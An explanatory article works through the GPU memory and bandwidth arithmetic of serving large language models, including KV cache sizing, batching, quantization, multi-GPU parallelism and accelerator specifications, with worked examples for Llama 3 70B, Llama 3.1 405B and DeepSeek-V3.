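# Hardware requirements for frontier AI models: GPU memory, multi-GPU inference and the compute gap to AGI

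## What must fit in memory, and what sets the speed

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text that is often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers using an enormous body of text and, for the largest models, occupies a supercomputer for weeks. The numbers then stay fixed during inference, which means running the finished model to answer people. When someone asks whether a model "fits" on a machine, they nearly always mean for inference.

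Both kinds of work run mostly on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many multiplications and additions at once. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put GPUs at roughly 80% of AI chip revenue and cite a projection that the American company NVIDIA will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade. A GPU normally keeps the numbers it is working on in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. HBM is fast, but each GPU has little of it. NVIDIA lists 80 GB for the H100, its main data-centre GPU of 2022, while the largest models now have more than a trillion parameters and need many GPUs working together.

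Some writers expect a shortage of memory or chips to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, while others expect hardware to keep pace. Both groups base their arguments on how many bytes a model occupies, how fast a chip can read them, and how much arithmetic the chip can do.

### The memory sum

The memory that a running model needs comes to:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + overhead

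The memory needed for a model's weights is easy to calculate. It is the number of parameters multiplied by the precision, which is the number of bytes used to store each one. Precision is 2 bytes at 16-bit, 1 at 8-bit and 0.5 at 4-bit. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters, so its weights take 350 GB at 16-bit, more than four H100s can hold.

Storing the numbers at lower precision, called quantization, reduces the memory they need in proportion. Some accuracy is lost, though often little. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, a method that reduces weights to three or four bits each with minimal loss. A model's intermediate results are harder to compress than its weights, because in models beyond about 6.7 billion parameters a few channels carry values around a hundred times larger than the rest, and plain 8-bit storage handles them badly.

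The sum counts all the parameters, including those a given token never uses. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, but each token uses only 12.9 billion of them, called the active parameters. At 16-bit precision, the model still occupies 93.4 GB, since the next token may need different experts.

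NVIDIA's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* calculates the memory needed for an MoE model with 1.8 trillion parameters, a size that matches an unconfirmed public estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. At 4-bit precision the weights take 900 GB, so the company gives a minimum of five GPUs with 192 GB each. However, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) lists 1,440 GB for a server of eight such GPUs, or 180 GB each. At that capacity, five GPUs hold exactly 900 GB, which leaves no room to store any conversation tokens.

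Overhead covers working space for intermediate results, the serving software's own buffers, and memory that the software reserves but never fills. Early serving systems reserved space for the longest answer a user might request. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) cites measurements in which this wasted 60 to 80% of the memory meant for conversations. Most serving software now allocates the space in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, which cut the waste to under 4%.

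### The KV cache

The middle term of the sum is the one that grows while people use the model. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the newest token's query with each earlier token's key to score how much that earlier token matters, then averages the earlier values, weighted by those scores.

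An earlier token's key and value never change, because each token looks only backwards. Recomputing them for every new token would be pure waste, so the machine stores them. This store is the KV cache. Its size follows from counting what goes in. There is one key and one value (a factor of 2) for every layer, and within each layer for every KV head, a head being one of several attention calculations that run side by side. Each key or value contains as many numbers as the head dimension, and all of this repeats for every token of every user:

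KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens × users

Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 8 KV heads of dimension 128. At 16-bit precision, its KV cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. A 4,096-token conversation takes 537 MB, and a 131,072-token conversation takes 17.2 GB, slightly more than the 16 GB of the weights themselves. "Tokens" includes the prompt, the answer so far and any hidden reasoning the model writes before answering. "Users" means requests in progress at the same time, so one person running several AI agents counts several times.

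Cache size has little to do with model size. In GPT-3, each attention head keeps its own keys and values, and Patel and Singh calculate that a 128K context, far beyond what the model supports, would need 618 GB of cache, compared with 350 GB for the weights. Grouped-query attention, which the Llama 3 models use, shrinks the cache by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. According to Singh's table, Llama 2 13B, which doesn't share them, stores 0.82 MB per token, while Llama 3.1 405B, about thirty times larger, stores 0.52 MB. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses keys and values together into 576 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek-V2 has 60 layers, so at 16-bit precision it stores 69,120 bytes per token, about half of what the much smaller Llama 3 8B needs.

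None of this changes the last two factors in the formula, so the cache still doubles when conversations get twice as long or when the number of simultaneous users doubles. An H100 holding Llama 3 8B at 16-bit has about 64 GB left for the cache, which is enough for 488,000 tokens by Singh's capacity formula. That is room for about 119 conversations of 4,096 tokens, or three of 131,072.

### Why writing is slower than reading

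A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it.

To produce one token for one user during decode, the GPU must read every weight of a dense model from memory once. It does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, which count as two floating-point operations (FLOPs). A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so decode needs one FLOP per byte read. The H100 can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit FLOPs a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can do about 295 FLOPs for every byte it reads. With a single user, its arithmetic units therefore spend nearly all their time waiting for data, and Singh notes that it runs at 1/295 of its arithmetic capacity.

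Reading speed therefore caps writing speed:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of active weights + bytes of that user's KV cache)

For Llama 3 8B on one H100 with a short conversation, this gives 3,350 ÷ 16, or about 210 tokens per second. With a full 131,072-token cache, the GPU must read 33 GB for each token, and the cap falls to about 100 tokens per second. This cap doesn't apply to prefill, because the GPU reads the weights once for the whole prompt. At its peak rates, the same H100 could process a 10,000-token prompt in about 0.2 seconds but would need about 50 seconds to generate 10,000 tokens for one user.

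These are upper limits from specifications, and Singh is explicit that the formulas produce derived quantities and not measurements. Real systems stay below them.

### Batching

The remedy for idle arithmetic is to serve many people at once. A batch is the set of requests that a machine processes together. In one decode step it reads the weights a single time, uses them for everybody, and writes one token for each user. The caches are private, however. Every user's cache has to come out of memory separately, so the bytes per step are the weights plus the number of users times the cache of each. Applying this to Llama 3 8B at 16-bit on one H100 gives these ceilings:

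| Users at once | Tokens of context each | Read per step | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 16.5 GB | 203 | 203 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 20.3 GB | 165 | 1,320 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 33.2 GB | 101 | 3,230 |
| 96 | 4,096 | 67.5 GB | 50 | 4,760 |
| 3 | 131,072 | 67.5 GB | 50 | 149 |

Serving 32 users at once instead of one multiplies the output by sixteen and only halves each person's speed, which is why commercial services process many requests together. The last two rows have the same number of cached tokens and take the same time per step, but each step advances 96 answers in the first of these rows and three in the second. This is the main reason long contexts are expensive.

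Singh defines a crossover, the context length at which the machine reads as many bytes of cache as of weights. For Llama 3 8B, it is about 122,500 tokens with one user, 3,800 with 32 users and 479 with 256. If the H100 read only weights, it would need a batch of about 295 to keep its arithmetic units fully busy, but at that batch size it reads more cache than weights once conversations exceed about 400 tokens. Singh concludes that decode is "memory bound everywhere that matters". Patel and Singh, however, count the feed-forward blocks as limited by arithmetic at large batch sizes. The two positions are compatible because feed-forward blocks read only shared weights, while attention reads each user's private cache. Singh's crossover figures are for Llama models with an uncompressed 16-bit cache, and a design with a smaller cache per token reaches the crossover at a longer context.

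Compressing the cache speeds up generation more when the cache makes up more of the data read at each step. Storing it at 4-bit cuts it to a quarter of its size, but for one Llama 3 8B user at 128,000 tokens, generation is only about 1.6 times faster because the machine still has to read the weights from memory at every step. With dozens of long conversations in the batch, the speedup approaches four times.

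When an MoE model serves a single user, each token requires reading only the active parameters, so only those count towards the speed cap. For Mixtral at 16-bit, they take up 25.8 GB of the 93.4 GB in memory. In a large batch, different tokens use different experts, so the amount read climbs back towards the total. Each expert then serves several tokens per read, so the saving does not vanish, but a small batch gets little of this sharing.

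An operator thus trades interactivity, the tokens per second that each user sees, against the machine's total throughput. As a yardstick, NVIDIA puts average reading speed at 5–6 words per second, which it converts to 15–18 tokens, a generous figure since most English words take one or two tokens. Prefill for a long prompt can stall the answers other users are receiving, so serving software splits prefill into chunks and adds new requests to the batch as old ones finish. Larger chunks give the new user a first token sooner but delay everyone else's answers more. Many operators avoid this conflict by running prefill and decode on different servers.

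### Splitting a model across GPUs

Engineers can divide inference work across GPUs in several ways. The simplest, data parallelism, puts a complete copy of the model on each GPU or group of GPUs and divides the users among the copies. This adds capacity for more users but does not help fit a model whose weights exceed one GPU's memory.

Tensor parallelism cuts the matrices in every layer into slices and gives each GPU one slice. The GPUs read their slices at the same time, so their bandwidths add up, and they can generate a single user's answer faster than one GPU could. Eight H100s together read 26.8 TB/s. However, after each attention block and each feed-forward block, the GPUs must combine their partial results before any of them can continue. A 32-layer model therefore needs 64 exchanges per token.

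Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a set of consecutive layers. A token passes through the GPUs in order, with one small message at each handover. Because only one GPU works on a given token at a time, the user gets an answer no faster than from a single GPU large enough to hold the model. Total throughput stays high if other requests keep the waiting GPUs busy.

Expert parallelism places an MoE model's experts on different GPUs. Each token is sent to the GPUs that hold its experts and the results are sent back, so each GPU may need to exchange data with every other GPU at every MoE layer. The number of experts limits how many GPUs they can be spread across. NVIDIA's 1.8-trillion-parameter example has 16 experts, and DeepSeek-V3 has 256.

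Operators usually mix these methods. In its example, NVIDIA counts 73 ways to arrange the model on 64 GPUs. Compared with splitting by expert alone, splitting 16 ways by expert and into four pipeline stages doubled interactivity and reduced throughput by about 10%. Combining all three methods gave three times the throughput of tensor parallelism alone at the same interactivity. These figures come from a vendor and describe a model that outsiders cannot run, so they are a better guide to the general trade-off than to its exact size.

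All of this depends on the links between GPUs. The GPUs joined by the fastest links form the scale-up domain, commonly eight in a server or 72 in a rack. NVIDIA's fast link, NVLink, carries 0.9 TB/s per H100 and 1.8 TB/s per GPU in the next generation, Blackwell, counting both directions. Traffic between domains uses an ordinary data-centre network, which is far slower. For its eight-GPU B300 board, NVIDIA lists 14.4 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 1.6 TB/s of network bandwidth, a ninefold difference. Tensor and expert parallelism therefore tend to stay inside the domain, while pipeline parallelism can extend beyond it because it needs few handovers.

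The speed of a link between GPUs depends on its latency as well as its bandwidth. In Llama 3 8B, the result that the GPUs exchange for one token is a list of 4,096 numbers, or about 8 KB at 16-bit. A 0.9 TB/s link moves that in roughly a hundredth of a microsecond, which is less than the fixed delay of starting and routing the message. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue on these grounds that latency matters more than bandwidth for decode, which sends small messages frequently, although designers built today's links for training and put bandwidth ahead of latency.

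Ordinary server memory is cheaper and more plentiful than HBM, but a GPU reads it too slowly for the cache to stay there during decode. The PCIe connection between them runs at about 64 GB/s, some fifty times slower than the H100 reads its own HBM, so a user with a 17.2 GB cache would wait over a quarter of a second for each token. The server can still store the caches of paused conversations in ordinary memory and copy them back to HBM before decode resumes.

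### Current accelerators

Makers advertise the memory physically present on the chip package, but software can often use less. For example, *Air & Liquid-Cooled B300 Systems*, from the server manufacturer Supermicro, lists 288 GB of "Physical GPU memory" for each GPU in its B300 server. NVIDIA gives a total of 2.1 TB for eight of these GPUs, which works out to about 262 GB each. The table shows both per-GPU figures.

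| Chip and system | GPUs in scale-up domain | Nominal memory per GPU | Per GPU, from system total | Memory of whole system | Bandwidth per GPU | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 80 GB | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | 3.35 TB/s | NVIDIA |
| H200 server | 8 | 141 GB | 141 GB | 1.1 TB | 4.8 TB/s | AceCloud, quoting NVIDIA |
| B200 server | 8 | 192 GB | 180 GB | 1.44 TB | 8 TB/s | NVIDIA, Singh |
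| GB200 rack | 72 | 192 GB | 186 GB | 13.4 TB | 8 TB/s | NVIDIA |
| B300 server | 8 | 288 GB | about 262 GB | 2.1 TB | 7.75 TB/s | NVIDIA, Supermicro |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 288 GB | about 278 GB | 20 TB | 8 TB/s | NVIDIA |
| Rubin server | 8 | 288 GB | about 250 GB | 2 TB | about 16 TB/s | TechRadar |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 288 GB | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 19.2 TB/s | NVIDIA |
| AMD MI455X rack | 72 | 432 GB | about 431 GB | 31 TB | 23.3 TB/s | Hardwareluxx |

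The B and GB names belong to the Blackwell generation, and Rubin is its 2026 successor. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that NVIDIA edited its product pages in early September 2026 without an announcement, lowering Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s per GPU and NVLink from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. The eight-GPU server's specifications fell more than the rack's, with memory dropping from 2.3 to 2 TB. NVIDIA has not explained the changes. The German site Hardwareluxx, in *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, attributes the NVLink cut to trouble with signal quality and says the rack from AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, now has higher specified memory and bandwidth. Neither company's figures come from a benchmark.

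Dividing a GPU's memory by its bandwidth gives the time it needs to read everything it holds, which is 24 milliseconds on an H100, about 34 on a B300 and 15 on a Rubin GPU in a rack. A chip full of dense weights and active caches must read all of it at every step, so no user can get more than about 42 tokens per second on the H100, 30 on the B300 or 67 on the Rubin GPU. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 at about the same bandwidth, so it can hold bigger batches and longer conversations, but it serves each conversation more slowly when full.

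### The memory wall

The memory wall is the growing gap between how fast processors calculate and how fast memory can supply them with data. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, found that from 2012 to 2022 the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs grew 80-fold, or about 55% a year, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold, or about 33% a year. They expect the gap to keep widening.

Ma and Patterson's factor of 80 needs careful interpretation because it refers to 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations but language models do not use. NVIDIA has not raised its GPUs' 64-bit speed since 2022. It lists 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second for the H100 and 33 trillion for Rubin, while bandwidth per GPU rose almost sixfold over the same period. By Ma and Patterson's measure, the gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth has therefore been closing.

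The picture is more mixed at the precisions models run at. Leaving out the caches, reading a dense model's weights at 8-bit stops being the bottleneck once the batch reaches about 295 users on an H100, 281 on a B200 and 456 on Rubin. At 16-bit, Rubin needs only 208, fewer than the H100. The required batch size therefore stayed roughly the same from the H100 to Blackwell, then rose for low-precision work, where NVIDIA has added most of the new arithmetic capacity. At either precision, a server needs hundreds of simultaneous users to keep the processor busy, but reading their caches would dominate memory traffic long before the batch got that large.

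Memory limits are hard to fix quickly because of both physics and manufacturing. Fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules in the older process that Patel and Singh use for comparison, while a calculation on the chip takes a few. Memory chips are also improving slowly. A single HBM stack went from 128 GB/s and 4 GB in 2013 to about 2,000 GB/s and up to 64 GB with HBM4 in 2026, but much of the added capacity came from increasing the number of layers from four to sixteen. The density of each chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but Ma and Patterson expect the next fourfold gain after the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 to take more than ten years.

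## Llama 3 70B: a dense model on one eight-GPU server

Meta's Llama 3 70B is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, released in 2024. Newer models have long overtaken it, but Meta published its weights and exact dimensions, so its hardware needs can be calculated. The first release handled 8,192 tokens of context, according to *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025). Version 3.1 raised the limit to about 128,000 tokens (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, 2026), so the long conversations below assume that version or its successor, 3.3.

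### Fitting the model into memory

At 16-bit precision, the weights take 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB. The model has 80 layers with 8 KV heads of dimension 128, so each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes (0.33 MB) of KV cache. A 128,000-token conversation therefore takes 41.9 GB of cache.

A single H100 has 80 GB of memory, 60 GB too little to hold the weights. At this precision, one H100 suits dense models of about half the size. *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-billion-parameter model, whose weights leave 16 GB free, enough for at most eight requests of 8,000 tokens each.

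Two H100s can load Llama 3 70B, but they have only 20 GB left for everything else. That is enough for about 61,000 tokens, less than half of the model's full context, so the pair cannot serve even one person who uses all of it. The same 20 GB can hold 59 shorter conversations of 1,024 tokens each.

*Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (Salaria, Liu and Gonzalez, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B at 16-bit on up to eight H100s with 1,024-token prompts. Two cards gave the most output per card at every batch size up to 96. By the memory sum, 96 such prompts need 32 GB of cache, more than two cards have left after loading the weights, so the serving software probably kept some prompts waiting. Four cards gave the most output per card at batch sizes of 128 and 192, and eight did so only above that. The IBM team called eight cards "overkill" for most of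 the batch sizes it tried.

Eight cards make more sense for long conversations. Together they have 640 GB of memory, which leaves 500 GB after the weights, enough for 1.5 million tokens. That is eleven conversations of 128,000 tokens, and a twelfth would need about 3 GB more. If the operator reserves a tenth of the memory for overhead, only ten fit. The same 500 GB would hold nearly 1,500 conversations of 1,024 tokens.

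### How fast it can answer one person

Two H100s read memory at 6.7 TB/s, which caps a single user at 48 tokens per second. Eight H100s read at 26.8 TB/s, which raises the cap to 191. A full 128,000-token cache adds 42 GB to the data read at each step and lowers the cap on eight cards to 147.

Real hardware falls well short of this. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that an H100 sustains 75% of its peak memory bandwidth, and adds the delays from splitting each layer across GPUs. Eight GPUs need about 9 microseconds to combine their partial results and another 4 to launch the next calculation. Erdil counts four such rounds per layer, or 4.2 milliseconds per token over 80 layers. Reading the weights takes another 7 milliseconds, so one user gets about 90 tokens per second, less than half the cap. With two GPUs, the user gets about 32. Erdil says a small group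 of GPUs may need fewer rounds, and with two per layer, eight GPUs would reach about 110 tokens per second.

Four times the hardware therefore gives roughly three times the speed. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) also finds that inference scales poorly with the number of GPUs. It compares predictions with NVIDIA's timings for the Llama 2 models, including a 70B version, on one to eight GPUs with one user.

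Erdil cites a 2024 measurement by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis of about 150 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B from the provider Fireworks. That is below the cap of 191 but above what Erdil's delays permit at 16-bit precision. Erdil found that ordinary decoding could not match Fireworks' combination of speed and price, even with 8-bit weights, and inferred that Fireworks used speculative decoding or something similar. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Erdil estimates that this can halve the time per token here. Fireworks' hardware and precision are unknown, so this measurement cannot confirm either limit for a plain eight-card server.

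The IBM measurements come from known hardware, though with many users at once. Four H100s served 192 users while keeping the wait for each token within 50 milliseconds, or at least 20 tokens per second per user. Reading the 204 GB of weights and cache for that batch at 13.4 TB/s takes about 15 milliseconds, which sets the minimum time per token. Since 192 was the largest batch to meet the 50-millisecond limit, the actual time was probably well above that minimum.

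Adding GPUs beyond one server speeds up responses for a single user only up to a point, because exchanging data between GPUs takes longer as the group grows. With 8-bit weights and speculative decoding, Erdil estimates that the fastest setup uses 24 GPUs and generates 189 tokens per second. After weighing speed against cost, he arrives at seven GPUs, close to a standard eight-GPU server, serving 136 users at 107 tokens per second each.

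### Storing it at 8-bit and 4-bit

Lower precision shrinks the weights to 70 GB or 35 GB, so the model fits on one H100. The operator can quantize the cache separately. The last two columns of the table count 128,000-token conversations on eight H100s, with no allowance for overhead.

| Weights stored at | Size of weights | Left on one H100 | Left on two | Left on eight | Conversations, 16-bit cache | Conversations, cache at same precision as weights |
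|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 140 GB | does not fit | 20 GB | 500 GB | 11 | 11 |
| 8-bit | 70 GB | 10 GB | 90 GB | 570 GB | 13 | 27 |
| 4-bit | 35 GB | 45 GB | 125 GB | 605 GB | 14 | 57 |

Quantizing the weights makes the most difference on a small machine. A single H100 can hold the 4-bit weights and one full conversation, but it cannot load the model at 16-bit. On eight cards, 4-bit weights make room for only three more conversations because the 16-bit weights take up a modest share of the total memory. Most of the gain on eight cards comes from shrinking the cache.

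The speed cap on eight cards doubles to 383 tokens per second at 8-bit and doubles again to 766 at 4-bit. Including Erdil's delays lowers these figures to about 130 and 170, because smaller weights don't shorten the exchanges between GPUs. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports a 1.8-fold speedup from switching to 8-bit when generating answers to train a reasoning model. The lower precision accounted for a factor of 1.4, and the rest came from an optimisation that the freed memory made possible.

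Storing a model's weights at 4-bit loses some quality. For *The case for 4-bit precision* (2022), Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments on models of 19 million to 176 billion parameters. They found that 4-bit weights almost always gave the best accuracy for a given amount of memory. A larger model at 4-bit therefore usually beats a smaller one at 8-bit that takes up the same space, though the same model at 16-bit may still be better. *Benchmarking quantized LLaMa-based models on the Brazilian Secondary School Exam* (2023) repeats an estimate by the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running models on home computers, that 4-bit storage worsens perplexity by about 2%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text.

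Topcu and colleagues (2026) still describe the accuracy loss from 4-bit and 6-bit formats as minimal, but they take this from earlier work and do not test it. A small change in perplexity is also weak evidence about performance on long tasks. A model that predicts ordinary text almost as well as it did before quantization might make more mistakes in a proof of several thousand tokens, where one wrong step can invalidate the rest.

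Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025) report in *XQUANT* that existing methods keep their accuracy with a 4-bit cache but often lose it at lower precision. Singh reaches nearly the same conclusion from a survey of published results. An 8-bit cache loses no accuracy, and a 4-bit cache loses almost none if the software treats the few channels with very large values separately. At 2-bit, simple rounding adds more than one point of perplexity, while a more careful method, KIVI, adds between 0.03 and 0.3. Singh warns against comparing these figures with one another because they come from papers that used different tests.

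### When a smaller cache makes the model faster

Singh, who works for the server maker Dell, wrote *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* partly to explain why researchers report such different speedups from compressing the cache. Singh uses calculation alone to find the maximum speed of Llama 3 70B at 16-bit, assuming that software reaches the full bandwidth and unpacks the compressed cache instantly.

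The GPUs read mostly weights when little text is cached, and mostly cache past the crossover. Past a second limit, the weights and cache no longer fit in memory together, and the operator has to add GPUs or move part of the cache to slower memory.

For Llama 3 70B the crossover comes at 427,000 tokens per user with one user, 53,400 with eight, 13,400 with 32 and 1,700 with 256. The cache totals 140 GB in each case. The crossover is the same on every chip, because Singh's formula for it contains only the model's dimensions, the precision and the batch size, although his abstract calls it "hardware-specific". The capacity limit does differ by chip. An H100 cannot hold the model, while NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI300X, with 192 GB each, have room for 159,000 tokens beside the weights. If software can use only the 180 GB per GPU implied by NVIDIA's server total, the B200's limit is about 122,000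 tokens, and the 128,000-token conversation that Singh places on one B200 does not quite fit.

A single B200 runs out of memory long before the cache outgrows the weights, so it never reaches the middle regime. A server of eight H100s reaches it with the fourth full conversation and has room for eleven.

Compressing the cache by a factor c leaves the weights untouched, so the speedup is:

speedup = (weights + cache) ÷ (weights + cache ÷ c)

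For one user with 128,000 tokens of context, each decode step reads 140 GB of weights and 42 GB of cache. Storing the cache at 2-bit, an eightfold compression, cuts the total from 182 to 145 GB and makes decode 1.25 times faster. Singh calculates that this raises the user's speed on a B200 from 44 to 55 tokens per second. Deleting the cache, if that were possible, would make decode only 1.3 times faster.

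These are the caps for eight H100s as they fill up, with every conversation at 128,000 tokens:

| Conversations | Cache | Read per step | Tokens/s for each user | Speedup from a 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 GB | 182 GB | 147 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 126 GB | 266 GB | 101 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 461 GB | 601 GB | 45 | 2.4 |

Singh's larger figure, a 4.8-fold speedup from a 2-bit cache, is for 32 users with 128,000 tokens each. Without compression, their caches and the model weights would take nearly 1.5 TB, slightly more than the memory of a server with eight B200s. Singh acknowledges that this speedup is a ratio of bytes that one GPU could not hold. An operator with that load would have to buy a bigger machine or compress the cache to fit all 32 users, regardless of speed.

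Actual speedups are lower, because the GPU has to unpack the cache before using it. Singh cites tests in which unpacking added 20 to 90% to the running time when the software did not integrate it into the attention calculation. Tomar and colleagues use the GPU's idle arithmetic capacity to shrink the cache. Their method stores each layer's input instead of the keys and values, and recomputes both from it at every step. For models with grouped-query attention, such as Llama 3, a refined version cut the cache by a factor of 6.7 while raising perplexity by about 0.1. Tomar and colleagues expect the extra computation to help more on future chips if arithmetic keeps improving faster than memory.

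Some systems discard old tokens from the cache. One method keeps a quarter of them and retained 96 to 98% of its score on a set of long-document tasks. Singh warns that accuracy can drop suddenly on questions whose answer lies in the discarded part, and advises against deleting anything when users need to look up details.

Sharing cached tokens between users is lossless. If eight people ask about the same 96,000-token document and each adds 32,000 tokens of their own, the server can store the document's cache once, which reduces the total cache from 336 to 115 GB. Each decoding step still reads the shared part once per user, so decoding is no faster, but the server can fit more users in memory.

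Saving the cache of a paused conversation also avoids a long wait. Singh estimates that a B200 needs 25 seconds to recompute this model's cache for 128,000 tokens, but only 0.7 seconds to copy it back from the server's ordinary memory. In *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference*, Ding, Nishant and colleagues (2026) measured copying on two H200s and found it 2.7 to 51 times faster than recomputing, depending on prompt length and batch size. They work for Marvell, which makes memory hardware for this purpose, but their result is consistent with Singh's estimate.

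### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the 70B model. Its weights take 810 GB at 16-bit, more than the 640 GB of eight H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own paper, describes running it on 16 GPUs in two machines, with tensor parallelism inside each machine and pipeline parallelism between them. That leaves 470 GB for the cache. The cache grows much less than the weights do, to 66 GB for a 128,000-token conversation, so seven such conversations fit. Only one machine at a time works on a given token, so the cap for one user is 33 tokens per second. A single server of eight H200s, the setup Ding and colleagues used, has about 1.1 TB, enough for the weights and four long conversations, with a cap of 47 tokens per second. Eight H100s can hold the model and three conversations at 8-bit, or six at 4-bit. The crossover,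 where the cache is as large as the 16-bit weights, is at 1.57 million tokens, or about twelve full conversations. Neither 16-bit setup can hold that many, so compressing the cache would let either serve more people but would give each of them little extra speed.

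## DeepSeek-V3: why one model is served across hundreds of GPUs

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. A single server can run the model, but DeepSeek's first published design spread it over 320 GPUs, and the company later served it to the public on groups of 144. The model needs only a fraction of these GPUs' combined memory, but the extra GPUs let DeepSeek answer thousands of people at once at a low cost per answer.

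DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepSeek trained it largely in 8-bit arithmetic, so the weights take up 671 GB before any compression. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which is 31 GB too little. DeepSeek uses H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, which have the same memory but slower links. Eight H200s have about 1.1 TB, which leaves 457 GB for conversations, and *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) describes running V3 on such a server. At 4-bit, the weights shrink to 336 GB, which would fit on five H100s.

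### What latent attention saves

V3's cache is small for a model of its size. Each layer has 128 attention heads, and storing a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each of them would take 32,768 numbers per token. Multi-head latent attention stores 576, as it does in DeepSeek-V2. It squeezes the token's state into a list of 512 numbers, from which learned matrices can rebuild the keys and values of every head. The other 64 numbers record the token's position, which the compressed list does not carry. Over 61 layers at 16-bit precision this comes to:

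61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

Storing every head's keys and values would take 4 MB per token, 57 times as much as latent attention, but hardly any large models do this now. Grouped-query attention with eight KV heads, as in Llama 3, is more common and would need about 250 KB in a model of V3's depth, 3.6 times as much as latent attention. Comparing whole models, Zhao and colleagues find that Llama 3.1 405B stores 7.3 times as much per token as V3. Rebuilding the keys and values from the latent vector takes extra arithmetic, but a GPU usually has spare compute during decode.

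A 128,000-token conversation with V3 therefore occupies 9 GB, compared with 42 GB for Llama 3 70B. Eight H200s can hold V3's 8-bit weights and 50 such conversations.

### Why a mixture of experts needs a crowd

In 58 of its 61 layers, V3 has 256 experts that the router chooses among, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The router sends each token to eight of the 256, or one in 32. A lone user therefore needs very little of the model at each step, but a second user's token will mostly go to different experts. If tokens choose evenly and independently, the share of a layer's experts that a batch needs is:

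share of experts in use = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^users

The table applies this to V3 at 8-bit precision on eight H200s, with 4,096 tokens of context per user. The speeds are upper limits set by memory bandwidth and exclude the time the GPUs spend exchanging data.

| Users at once | Experts in use | Read per step | Read per token written | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
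| 1 | 3% | 38 GB | 38 GB | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 8 | 22% | 166 GB | 21 GB | 231 | 1,850 |
| 32 | 64% | 443 GB | 14 GB | 87 | 2,770 |
| 64 | 87% | 604 GB | 9.4 GB | 64 | 4,070 |
| 256 | nearly all | 745 GB | 2.9 GB | 52 | 13,200 |
| 1,024 | all | 966 GB | 0.9 GB | 40 | 40,700 |

Going from one user to 32 multiplies DeepSeek-V3's total output by less than three, while the same step multiplied the output of Llama 3 8B by sixteen. Once a few hundred people are using the model at the same time, every expert is already in use, and serving another user requires little more than reading one more cache.

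Even then the GPUs are far from fully used. An H100 needs 295 tokens at a time to be fully occupied at 8-bit precision, but each expert receives only one token in 32, so giving every expert enough tokens takes about 9,400 simultaneous users. At 4,096 tokens per user, their caches would fill 2.7 TB, six times the memory eight H200s have left after loading V3.

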